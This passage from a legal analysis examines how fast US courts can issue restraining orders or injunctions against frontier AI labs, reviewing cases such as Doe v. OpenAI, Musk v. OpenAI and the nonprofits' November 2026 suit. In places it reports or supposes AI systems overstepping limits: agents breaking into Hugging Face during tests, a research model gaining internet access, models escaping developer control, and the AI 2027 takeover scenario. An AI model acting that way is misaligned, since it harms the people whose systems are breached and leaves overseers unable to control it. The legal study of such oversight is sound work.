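These suits grew out of harms to users, such as a chatbot giving children guidance on self-harm. This approach seems sensible because the attorney general starts with injuries that have already happened, under a law that clearly applies, and then asks for an order that also covers future models. But the judge may see little connection between those injuries and future models.

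An attorney general who is entitled to sue may still be slow. Florida's September motion was still pending in mid-November. In the meantime, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. Attorneys general are also politicians, elected in most states, and may not want to take on a large employer or a popular product. They could plausibly hesitate in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the economy is booming in late 2027.

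OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed the attorneys general of both states not to object when it restructured its business in October 2025. In return, it promised, among other things, that a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation could order the company to halt the release of a model, and that Delaware's attorney general would get advance notice of significant changes to corporate governance.

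The promises that the two offices announced do not include notice before OpenAI trains a new model, gives a model more autonomy or starts using one internally. The OpenAI committee's power to halt a release wouldn't cover the vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, since that model was already in use inside the company. Delaware might hear early about a new leadership structure, such as the scenario's Oversight Committee, but not about what that committee was going to decide.

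### Choosing a claim and proving it

The plaintiff must also name a law that the defendant is breaking. No US statute directly forbids building a model that might take over. Under SB 53, a developer must publish and follow a safety framework, but only the attorney general can enforce this, and the Act provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation. Private plaintiffs therefore have to rely on older, more general law, such as contract, consumer protection or nuisance, and a judge may need time to decide whether that law covers the danger.

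Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing CBS News, notes that another group of plaintiffs has sued for the opposite reason, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company illegally agreed to slow AI development. If that claim succeeded, labs that paused together would risk being sued.

A plaintiff can write a complaint from newspaper articles but needs stronger evidence to get an emergency order. Under Rule 65, a federal judge can grant a TRO without notice only if a sworn statement or sworn complaint gives specific facts. California's rules call for a declaration from someone with personal knowledge. For a danger inside a lab, that person is nearly always a current or former employee, who may have signed a confidentiality agreement and will probably want their own lawyer before making a sworn statement. An outside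 expert can explain test results, but only after someone has supplied them.

How long this takes depends mostly on whether there is a willing witness. Experienced lawyers who have one could perhaps file within a day or two, but without one they might never reach the point where a judge would grant an emergency order.

These requirements conflict. A plaintiff who sues early has plenty of time, but the harm looks speculative and the evidence consists of general warnings. Waiting for a leaked memo makes the harm easier to show but uses up most of the time available for a court to act. Judges have also refused temporary restraining orders to plaintiffs who knew about a problem and delayed suing.

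### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued early, filing a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team.

Their claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

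- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- work toward superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks)
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that could slip out of their developers' control

The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California is roughly something that harms health or interferes with property and affects a considerable number of people. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has hurt them in some special way. The groups treat the nuisance as an unfair business practice, possibly to avoid that requirement.

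Only the hacking and the escapes have clearly happened. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite the Australian breach, an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote data. They rely on news stories for these four incidents.

As evidence of the larger danger, the plaintiffs cite the companies' own statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. In a filing two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements are useful in court because a party generally can't object to its own words as hearsay. They would also help show that money couldn't repair the harm. But they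 don't give a date or identify a particular model, so they do little to show that the harm is imminent.

The groups allege that they were injured because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms threatened by the companies' models, Swenson reports. This claim closely fits the *Aetna* test. A federal court would probably have rejected it, since the Supreme Court said in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing." Even in California, the companies can argue that the groups would have spent the money on AI anyway, because warning about AI is a large part of what at least one of them does.

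The order they want is narrower than some headlines suggest. According to EconoTimes, it would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, and from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. ChatGPT and Claude would stay online. The second restriction addresses the cause of the short windows in *AI 2027*, where AI systems do the research. If such an order had been in force and obeyed in that story, OpenBrain would never have built Agent-4, and nobody would have needed a judge to act within days.

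A court may not have the power to order this. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the 63-page complaint, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this particular injunction much harder to make. Hetzscholdt thinks the groups tend to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Judges may also think that legislators should decide whether to freeze a whole industry. The plaintiffs' best reply is probably that the legislature deliberately made the law against unfair competition broad so that courts could deal with practices nobody had foreseen.

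The suit is not an emergency case so far. The groups asked for an injunction in their complaint, but news coverage of the filing mentions no request for a TRO or a preliminary injunction. Without such a request, any injunction would come only at the end of the case, which could take years. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and none of the companies had filed a response. California gives a defendant 30 days to respond after being served with the complaint, so even a company served on the day of filing would have until mid-December.

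## Temporary restraining orders: what a court can do in hours or days

Once a plaintiff has sworn evidence and a law to sue under, a judge can rule on a request for a temporary restraining order the same day. Several people and companies asked US courts for such orders in AI disputes in 2025 and 2026, and at least two succeeded. One order locked a single user's ChatGPT account, and the other stopped OpenAI from using one product name.

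### The steps under federal Rule 65

Rule 65(b) sets two conditions for a TRO without notice (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). One is that sworn facts "clearly show" that immediate and irreparable injury will happen before the other side can be heard. However serious the danger, the plaintiff has to show that the damage will happen before an AI lab's lawyers can get to a courtroom or a phone, which may take only hours for a large company.

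Second, the plaintiff's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to notify the other side and why the judge shouldn't require notice. The best reason not to require it is probably that a warning could trigger the harm. If a lab's managers plan to give a model control of their data centers on Monday, a call from a lawyer on Friday might lead them to do it that night.

The clerk's office assigns a judge, usually at random. Under Rule 77, federal district courts count as always open for filing papers and entering orders, and many have a duty judge for nights and weekends. In the deportation case *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), a judge in Washington, D.C., issued a TRO the same day the plaintiffs sued, a Saturday. Other requests take much longer. Rebecca Trinidad, who was suing OpenAI over copyright, asked for a TRO on July 18, 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California denied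 it on July 31, the same day it assigned the case to a new judge.

Rule 65 sets no deadline for ruling on a TRO request. A judge who grants a TRO without notice must record the date and hour, describe the injury, and explain why it is irreparable and why the other side got no notice. The plaintiff also has to post security, in an amount the judge sets, to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt from posting security.

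The 14-day limit then starts, and the judge can extend it once, to 28 days in total. The judge must hear the request for a preliminary injunction as early as possible, ahead of almost all other business. If the plaintiff isn't ready at that hearing, the judge must lift the TRO. A plaintiff who got the TRO with one whistleblower's statement therefore has a few weeks at most to build a fuller case.

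If a judge issues a TRO without notice to the restrained side, that side can ask the judge to dissolve it after giving the plaintiff two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. A lab that received such an order on Saturday could be arguing against it on Monday or Tuesday, so the plaintiff can count on only about two days of protection.

The 14-day limit covers only TROs issued without notice to the other side, so orders issued with notice can last longer. Cameo, a company that sells personalized celebrity videos, sued OpenAI for using the name "Cameo" in its video generator, Sora. On November 21, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025). It was due to expire on December 22, but the judge extended it by 45 days to allow more time to decide on an injunction, as Bloomberg Law reported in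 *OpenAI Temporary Ban on 'Cameo' Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025). With the extension, the order was set to last about two and a half months.

### California's procedure

In California courts, an "ex parte" request usually involves short notice to the other side rather than none. The California Rules of Court normally require the plaintiff to give notice by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, although a judge can accept shorter notice in exceptional circumstances.

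The notice cutoff matters most around weekends. A plaintiff who learned of a danger on a Friday afternoon would have missed the cutoff for a Monday hearing, but could give notice early on Monday and get a hearing on Tuesday, four days after learning of the danger. A federal duty judge might have ruled on Saturday.

If a California judge issues a TRO without notice, the Code of Civil Procedure requires a hearing on a preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. The federal limits are 14 and 28 days.

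Judges in other states can also insist on hearing both sides. In June 2026, a man suing Florida's governor asked for an emergency injunction without a hearing. The Pinellas County Circuit Court refused to consider the request without one and told him to schedule a hearing and notify everyone involved (*Order on the Verified Emergency Motion for Temporary Injunction*, 2026).

### Doe v. OpenAI: one user's account

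The best example of a fast order against a frontier lab comes from San Francisco. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for (1) a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), a woman represented by Edelson PC and suing as Jane Doe said that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues, and to encode a death threat. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but he went free on April 8 because the state had taken too long to transfer him from jail to a mental health facility.

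Doe's lawyers wrote to OpenAI the same day. They sued on Thursday, April 9, and emailed notice of the TRO request before 10 a.m. that day. They dated the application April 10, and the court held the hearing on Monday, April 13.

Judge Harold Kahn ruled that day. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction, and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17. Doe had asked for more, including warnings to the police and to other possible victims.

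The order came three days after the application, and two of those days were a weekend. But it came about seven and a half months after OpenAI's own systems flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in late August 2025. Doe had also reported the man to OpenAI in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but her lawyers say she heard nothing more.

OpenAI also had little reason to fight the request. It told the court that it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first heard about the situation. Edelson PC says that OpenAI promised the suspension on April 9, after OpenAI's lawyers learned of the TRO request. Either way, OpenAI suspended the account in response to a lawyer's letter, before any judge ruled. The order was still useful because it prevented OpenAI from restoring the man's access, as it had in 2025 soon after banning him. But the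 case is weak evidence of how fast a court would act against a lab that resisted.

### xAI v. Ellison: the cost of waiting

In the second case, an AI company asked for the order. Minnesota had passed a law, due to take effect on August 1, 2026, against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. On July 29, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to stop the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, from enforcing the law against the company.

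On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request for a temporary restraining order. In the *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, Frank pointed out that xAI had filed nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only three days before it took effect. "Such a delay," Frank wrote, "suggests that harm is not immediate." Frank had first told the two sides to try to agree to keep things as they were, so that the court could hear the case at normal speed. When they couldn't, Frank scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing for August 19, three weeks after the request.

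Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) calls Frank's reasoning a bit odd, because the law threatened xAI with a $500,000 penalty each time someone accessed, downloaded or used a banned tool, and because last-minute challenges to new laws are fairly common. The criticism seems right, since waiting to sue doesn't make a penalty any smaller. Still, plaintiffs have to expect that judges will reason as Frank did.

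Delay could be a serious problem for someone suing over AI risk, because the general warnings have been public for years. The four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 rely partly on the Hugging Face break-in from July. If they now asked for a TRO because of the break-in, the companies could ask why they had waited four months. A plaintiff with a newly leaked memo would be in a much better position if they sued within days of seeing it.

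### Hunt v. OpenAI: a halt across Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, requested a much broader TRO. On May 6, 2025, Hunt sued OpenAI in federal court without hiring a lawyer and asked the court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT and its other products anywhere in the state. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, Hunt described this as a pause until OpenAI adopted safety measures the company itself had called for, including devoting 20 percent of its resources to making AI safe, as it had earlier promised.

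No judge ruled on that TRO request. Hunt filed a new version of the complaint on May 22, which canceled the motion attached to the old one. Hunt asked for a TRO in the new complaint too, but a federal plaintiff has to request one in a separate motion, which Hunt didn't file. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on September 17, more than four months after the case began, because Hunt lacked standing.

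The court gave three main reasons:

- The harms were speculative. The judge went through the complaint and put the words "could", "may" and "potential" in italics.
- Nothing set Hunt apart from other residents of Hawaii. Hunt argued that expertise in AI safety was enough, but earlier rulings had rejected the same argument from other experts.
- An order against OpenAI wouldn't solve the problem, because other companies could go on offering similar AI systems in Hawaii.

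The third reason is the most troubling for anyone trying to prevent a takeover. Hunt replied that a court can act against the largest contributor to a problem even if others remain, and cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court's 2007 decision on greenhouse gases. The judge answered that Congress had specifically authorized that kind of lawsuit, but that no statute authorized Hunt's. A suit against one lab may therefore meet the objection that its rivals would build the dangerous system anyway. The four nonprofits sued all the labs, which meant asking a judge to stop an industry.

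The court let Hunt try again, so he filed another complaint and another request for an order. On October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI replied within a week that the harms were still speculative and that banning one company wouldn't prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). The outcome of the second request is unclear.

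A well-funded plaintiff with good lawyers would have avoided the mistake over the motion, but probably not the problem with standing.

### How long judges take to rule

The seven cases in the table aren't a representative sample, so their times can't show what is typical. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, has published case studies of emergency election lawsuits, but these lawsuits probably move faster than average because everyone knows the election date.

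| Case | What the plaintiff wanted | Requested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunell v. OpenAI (Vermont state court) | No changes to OpenAI's model | March 4, 2026 | Denied March 4 | Under 1 day |
| xAI v. Ellison (federal court, Minnesota) | No enforcement of a new law against xAI | July 29, 2026 | Denied July 31 | 2 days |
| Doe v. OpenAI (California state court) | One account locked, chat logs handed over | April 10, 2026 | Granted April 13 | 3 days |
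| Trinidad v. OpenAI (federal court, California) | An end to "all infringing deployment" | July 18, 2025 | Denied July 31 | 13 days |
| Hunt v. OpenAI (federal court, Hawaii) | No OpenAI products in Hawaii | May 6, 2025 | No ruling by May 22, when Hunt replaced the complaint | 16 days without a ruling |
| Cameo's suit against OpenAI (federal court, California) | No use of the name "Cameo" | Suit filed October 2025 | Granted November 21 | 3–7 weeks from the start of the suit |
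| Florida v. OpenAI (Florida state court) | No new models without independent guardrails | September 28, 2026 | Pending in mid-November | Over 6 weeks |

The date of Cameo's lawsuit comes from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of 'Cameo' Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026). Cameo may have asked for the TRO after suing, so the judge may have taken less time than the table shows. Florida asked for a temporary injunction, not a TRO, but its case is the closest so far to an attorney general asking a court to halt a lab quickly.

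Some of the fastest rulings were denials, since a judge needs only one good reason to deny a request. Seth Brunell believed that four conscious beings lived in OpenAI's software and that an update would destroy them. He asked the Vermont Superior Court to block the update, and Judge Daniel Richardson signed the denial, *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026), at 6:09 p.m. the same day. Richardson wrote that Brunell had no legal right to speak for the four beings and that money could make up for any income Brunell lost. If Brunell had won, OpenAI would have had to leave its model unchanged even if the update fixed a safety problem, so a careless TRO could make an AI emergency worse.

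### Why narrow orders come faster than broad ones

Part of the reason is how judges weigh harm. According to Edelson PC's application, a California judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win the case, and compares the harm from refusing the order with the harm from granting it. The stronger the plaintiff is on one, the less they need to show on the other. Doe's lawyers argued that locking one account would not harm OpenAI, so they didn't need to prove much about their chances of winning. A lab ordered to stop developing models could lose customers, staff and its lead over rivals, so its opponents would need a much stronger case, and would have to put it together within days.

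One could reply that an AI takeover would be so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs any harm to a lab, and the sliding scale seems to support this in principle. But the judge in Hawaii never compared harms, because Hunt lacked standing.

A narrow order is also easier to write and to undo. Rule 65(d) requires a judge to state the terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without relying on a reference to the complaint. An order to keep the account locked can be written in one sentence, and if the judge is wrong, OpenAI can unlock the account in May. An order against developing more dangerous AI would have to define which training runs, experiments and internal uses it covered. The judge would also have to decide how much security to demand, and security that reflected a big lab's possible losses could be more than a nonprofit owns.

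Broad requests also give the defendant more to dispute. After Florida sued OpenAI, the defendants moved the case to federal court, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida then asked for an injunction that would restrict new models and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) lists some of the evidence: the Hugging Face break-in, attempted hacks of US government websites, and reports of tens of thousands of other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the incidents that the companies and outside researchers had examined weren't known to have caused real-world harm. A judge has far more to work through here than in Doe's case, and there is no single date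 by which the harm will happen.

But a narrow request doesn't guarantee a fast order. Cameo asked OpenAI to stop using one word and still waited weeks, perhaps because nobody was in physical danger.

Someone trying to stop Agent-4 in *AI 2027* could ask for a narrow-sounding order, such as a two-week pause in using one model. But if the judge extended the TRO to 28 days, OpenBrain would lose about half of its two-month lead over DeepCent. Its lawyers would probably ask within days for the judge to dissolve the order.

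Orders about evidence would burden a lab much less. A judge could order OpenBrain to preserve its test results and give the safety team's memo to a state attorney general, much as Kahn gave OpenAI four days to hand over the chat logs. Agent-4 would keep running in the meantime, but the state would have evidence to present at the hearing on a preliminary injunction.

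## Preliminary injunctions: orders that take weeks

A federal TRO issued without notice normally expires within 28 days, so a plaintiff who wants to stop a lab for longer needs a preliminary injunction. In recent AI cases, federal judges have taken between two and a half weeks and three months to rule on one.

### The four-part test

Federal judges apply a test from the US Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The plaintiff has to show that:

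1. they are likely to win the case
2. they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
3. the hardship they face outweighs the hardship the injunction would cause the defendant
4. the injunction is in the public interest

*Winter* was a dispute over the Navy's plan to use sonar in 14 large training exercises off Southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. Sonar finds submarines by sending pulses of sound through the water and picking up the echoes. Environmental groups said that sonar seriously injures marine mammals and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental study first. The Navy replied that in 40 years of sonar training there, nobody had documented an injury to a marine mammal.

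A district judge let the exercises go ahead on several conditions, and the Navy challenged two of them. The two required crews to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to turn it down by six decibels when conditions let sound travel unusually far, according to *Winter v. NRDC* (2009), a law journal's note on the case. The Navy's own practice was to switch off at 200 yards, so the judge's zone covered about 120 times the area.

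The Supreme Court struck down both conditions. The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm as enough because the environmental groups had a strong legal case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this was too lenient and that the harm must be likely. He added that the Navy would have won even if the harm to the animals had been proven, because the public interest in realistic training outweighed that harm. Roberts relied heavily on sworn statements from senior officers. The Court never decided whether the Navy had broken the law. The exercises were due to end about two months after the ruling.

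The same reasoning could protect a frontier lab. If the Department of Defense told a judge that it depended on the lab's next model, or that a pause would let China catch up, the plaintiff would have to overcome the judge's deference to military experts. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain could easily get such a statement from the officials on its Oversight Committee. But claims of military need don't always succeed, as Roberts noted. A federal judge granted Anthropic an injunction against the Department of Defense in 17 days.

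The standard of proof for harm can determine whether a plaintiff gets an emergency order. In 2006, one of the same environmental groups won a TRO against sonar in a different Navy exercise, near Hawaii. The judge required only a "strong possibility" of irreparable harm because the group was likely to win, as Lightbody recounts in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2009). The Navy settled within days and agreed, among other things, not to use sonar within 25 nautical miles of a marine reserve. A plaintiff who could show only a strong possibility of harm would probably not get a TRO today.

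Some appeals courts still allow a looser version of the test. One is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most of the leading US labs are based. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described this version in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A plaintiff who raises "serious questions" about who is legally right can get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favor, but they must still show that irreparable harm is likely. This helps a plaintiff with an untested legal theory, but not one with weak evidence of danger. The Fourth Circuit, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina, gave up its flexible test after *Winter*.

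### Why it takes weeks

A preliminary injunction takes weeks mainly because the court lets both sides present their case. The table shows the usual schedule in the federal court for San Francisco and Oakland.

| Step | Usual time | What a judge can do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the defendant | At least 35 days between the request and the hearing | Shorten it to days, but not skip it |
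| Opposing brief and sworn statements | 14 days | Shorten it |
| The plaintiff's reply | 7 more days | Shorten it or do without |
| Early evidence-gathering | None, unless the judge allows it | Allow a few documents and interviews |
| Hearing | Hours, sometimes days | Limit witnesses, or rely on written statements if the key facts aren't in dispute |
| Decision | No deadline | Rule quickly, but with findings and reasons |
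| Security | Set with the order | Choose the amount |

Most deadlines for briefs are defaults, so a judge could tell a lab to answer by Wednesday and hold a hearing on Friday. But the rules entitle the defendant to notice and a fair chance to oppose the request. They also require the judge to explain the decision, partly so that an appeals court can review it.

Someone suing over a dangerous model would most want to keep the early evidence-gathering step, because the lab has the test results. It is also the easiest step for the lab to drag out, since its lawyers could object that the results are trade secrets or classified. The judge would then have to decide who may see them before anyone could use them.

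A plaintiff who already has a TRO gets a hearing sooner than one who doesn't, because the TRO will soon expire.

As with a TRO, Rule 65(c) requires the plaintiff to post security, usually a bond. If the injunction was wrong, the defendant can normally recover no more than the amount of the bond, so a lab has good reason to ask for a large one. If a lab persuaded the judge that a two-month halt would cost it $1 billion, a nonprofit would need an insurer willing to guarantee that amount.

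Judges in the Ninth Circuit may set the security a plaintiff must post at a token sum or at zero, and they often do so for plaintiffs who sue in the public interest. California's state courts don't require a state attorney general to post any. Security is therefore an obstacle mainly for private plaintiffs who ask for an order that would be expensive for the defendant.

### How long judges have taken

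The federal courts' regular statistics cover how long cases take from start to finish, but not how long judges take to rule on requests for preliminary injunctions. Congress also requires the courts to publish a twice-yearly list of the motions each judge has left undecided for more than six months. Six months is therefore long enough to embarrass a judge, but the list doesn't show how long rulings typically take.

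The AI cases are a limited substitute. Anthropic waited 17 days, and xAI waited 66. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, over a state law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and a judge denied the injunction on March 5, 2026. California has since urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold that denial, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

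Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI is part of a lawsuit the state filed on June 1, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. The state filed the request in a court in rural Highlands County, WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reported, and it was still pending in mid-November 2026. The case had already spent part of the summer in federal court. A lab can use up weeks this way without arguing about safety.

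A request to halt an AI lab could move faster or slower than these cases did. They drew press coverage and involved governments or wealthy companies, whose lawyers file long briefs. None of them involved a disaster that everyone agreed was days away, so a judge might well move faster in a real emergency. But xAI's case was largely about legal questions, whereas a request to halt a lab would also require the judge to settle a technical dispute between experts.

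### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-documented attempt to stop a frontier lab from doing something irreversible. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued in August 2024 over the nonprofit's plans to become a for-profit company. On November 29, he and xAI asked for a preliminary injunction. "Plaintiffs and the public need a pause," their lawyers wrote, according to *Elon Musk files for injunction to halt OpenAI's transition to a for-profit* (2024).

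Gonzalez Rogers held a three-hour hearing on February 4, 2025, and criticized the request as vague and broad, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). She denied the request on March 4. The process took 95 days, 67 before the hearing and 28 after it.

Musk's side had made four requests, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected each for a different reason:

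- **An order against telling investors not to fund OpenAI's rivals.** The evidence was three newspaper articles, which Gonzalez Rogers called "classic hearsay" and gave little weight. xAI couldn't produce a sworn statement from a single investor, and some of its other statements came too late to count. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the claim under oath. xAI had also raised over $11 billion, which made irreparable harm hard to believe.
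- **An order against sharing board members with Microsoft.** The two people concerned had already left OpenAI's board, so there was no continuing injury.
- **An order against self-dealing by OpenAI's leaders.** California law lets only certain people sue over this, such as the attorney general and current directors, and neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff qualified.
- **An order against the conversion itself.** Musk argued that his donations of more than $44 million had come with a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The proof was a set of friendly emails, and the judge called Musk's chances of winning "a toss-up."

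In the last ruling, Gonzalez Rogers accepted that if OpenAI had made a binding promise, the harm would be irreparable, and the hardships and the public interest would favor Musk. She denied the request only because she considered his chance of winning a toss-up rather than likely. She didn't explain why a toss-up fell short of the looser "serious questions" version of the test, which she had described earlier in the order.

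The treatment of the newspaper articles suggests that a leak may not be enough. A plaintiff who had only the newspaper story about Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would be in roughly the same position as xAI, and OpenBrain's chief executive could swear that the safety problems were under control. Judges may consider hearsay at this stage, but a copy of the memo, with a statement from someone who helped write it, would be far more useful.

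Instead of an injunction, Gonzalez Rogers offered Musk an early trial on the conversion, in the fall of 2025. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. The early trial began on April 27, 2026, about half a year later than offered, and the jury gave its verdict on May 18, according to the Associated Press (2026). It found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reported that jurors never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its founding mission. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

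OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, after the court had denied the injunction in March and before the trial. The denial was therefore the ruling that mattered most in practice. Nearly 18 months after the injunction request, no court had decided whether the conversion was lawful. An early trial can reasonably substitute for an injunction when the defendant's action can be undone later, but it would be of little use against a lab about to lose control of a model.

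### Asking a judge to halt a training run

Suppose a state attorney general asks a federal judge in California to stop a lab from training its next model until outsiders have checked its safeguards.

**Success in the case.** The state would have to rely on a general law, and its best argument would probably be that the lab broke a promise. If the lab told the public it would stop training after a certain test result, then got that result and kept training, the state could argue that the lab had deceived consumers. The lab could reply that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, as OpenAI did in Hawaii, according to the plaintiff's account in Scientific American.

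**Irreparable harm.** A lab would argue that training hurts nobody and that the state can seek an order later, before the model is deployed. That argument weakened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. A judge would still want evidence about the specific model and training run in the case.

The lab could also weaken the state's case by pausing before anyone sues. In Musk's case, the board members had left before he raised the issue in court, and Gonzalez Rogers held that he needed evidence that the problem would return. A lab that pauses only after being sued is in a weaker position, because it must show that it won't start again.

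**Hardship.** Labs save copies of a model during training, so they can stop and later resume from the last copy. A short halt would mainly leave chips idle and delay the lab relative to its competitors. OpenAI paused training for 11 days in September 2026, which makes it harder for a lab to claim that a pause of that length would ruin it. A halt of several months would do much more harm.

**The public interest.** The federal government's position could decide this factor. If it supported the state, the judge would have expert backing for a halt, but if it said the country needed the model, the lab could cite *Winter* in its favor.

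The state would probably lose if it had only general warnings about AI, but it would have a fair chance if it could show a broken promise, offered an insider's sworn statement and asked for a pause of a few weeks. It might do better still in a California court. When a law specifically allows the government to seek an injunction, and the government shows it will probably win, California judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant then must show it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

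### Does an unlikely catastrophe count as likely harm?

*Winter* requires that the harm be likely, so a small chance of an AI takeover does not seem to be enough to justify an injunction.

The argument for counting such risks anyway is that a judge should weigh how bad a harm is along with how probable it is. In 1986, Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit put the choice as a formula. If P is the chance that the plaintiff will win the case, the judge should grant the injunction when

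P × harm to the plaintiff from refusing > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant from granting

Suppose a plaintiff has a 20 percent chance of winning and a halt would cost the lab $10 billion. The right side of the formula is then 80 percent of $10 billion, or $8 billion. US agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the death of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. Multiplying that by the plaintiff's 20 percent chance of winning gives $880 trillion. The plaintiff would deserve the injunction if it cut the chance of all those deaths by more than about 1 in 110,000.

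Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in *Winter* offered some support for this kind of weighing. She wrote that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win, and that she didn't believe the majority had ended the practice. But someone suing to prevent an AI takeover would usually have a weak legal case.

The formula would let anyone who can describe a way for the world to end stop almost any project. In March 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists sent the first beam around the machine on September 10, while the case was still pending, and the court dismissed it later that month. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear wasn't enough to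 sue. Most people would say the courts got this right, even though no judge compared the tiny probability with the size of the loss.

Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, whereas some of the people who run AI labs have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. According to Bot Mutiny, the four nonprofits that sued in November 2026 quote Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." Taken literally, the remark meets the "likely" standard, but Tamlyn Hunt, who quoted a version of it while suing OpenAI himself, conceded that Altman was probably joking. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go really badly is more serious. It falls short if "likely" means more likely than not, though the Supreme Court has never attached a number to the word.

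Such estimates also don't show what a judge needs to know, which is how much one order, against one lab for a few months, would reduce the danger. Amodei's figure is about the future of AI as a whole. If rivals carried on, the order might barely reduce the danger, and it could even increase it if the halted lab were the most careful one. This seems a stronger objection than the improbability of the catastrophe, because it still applies when the judge accepts that the overall risk is large.

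A plaintiff could try to avoid the dispute by describing the harm differently. In the earlier example, managers plan to give a model control of their data centers on a set date. The handover is nearly certain, even though it is uncertain whether the model would misuse that control. The plaintiff could argue that the irreparable harm is losing the ability to switch the model off, and that this loss would make a judge's ruling at the end of the case worthless. A traditional purpose of preliminary injunctions is to keep the final ruling from becoming worthless.

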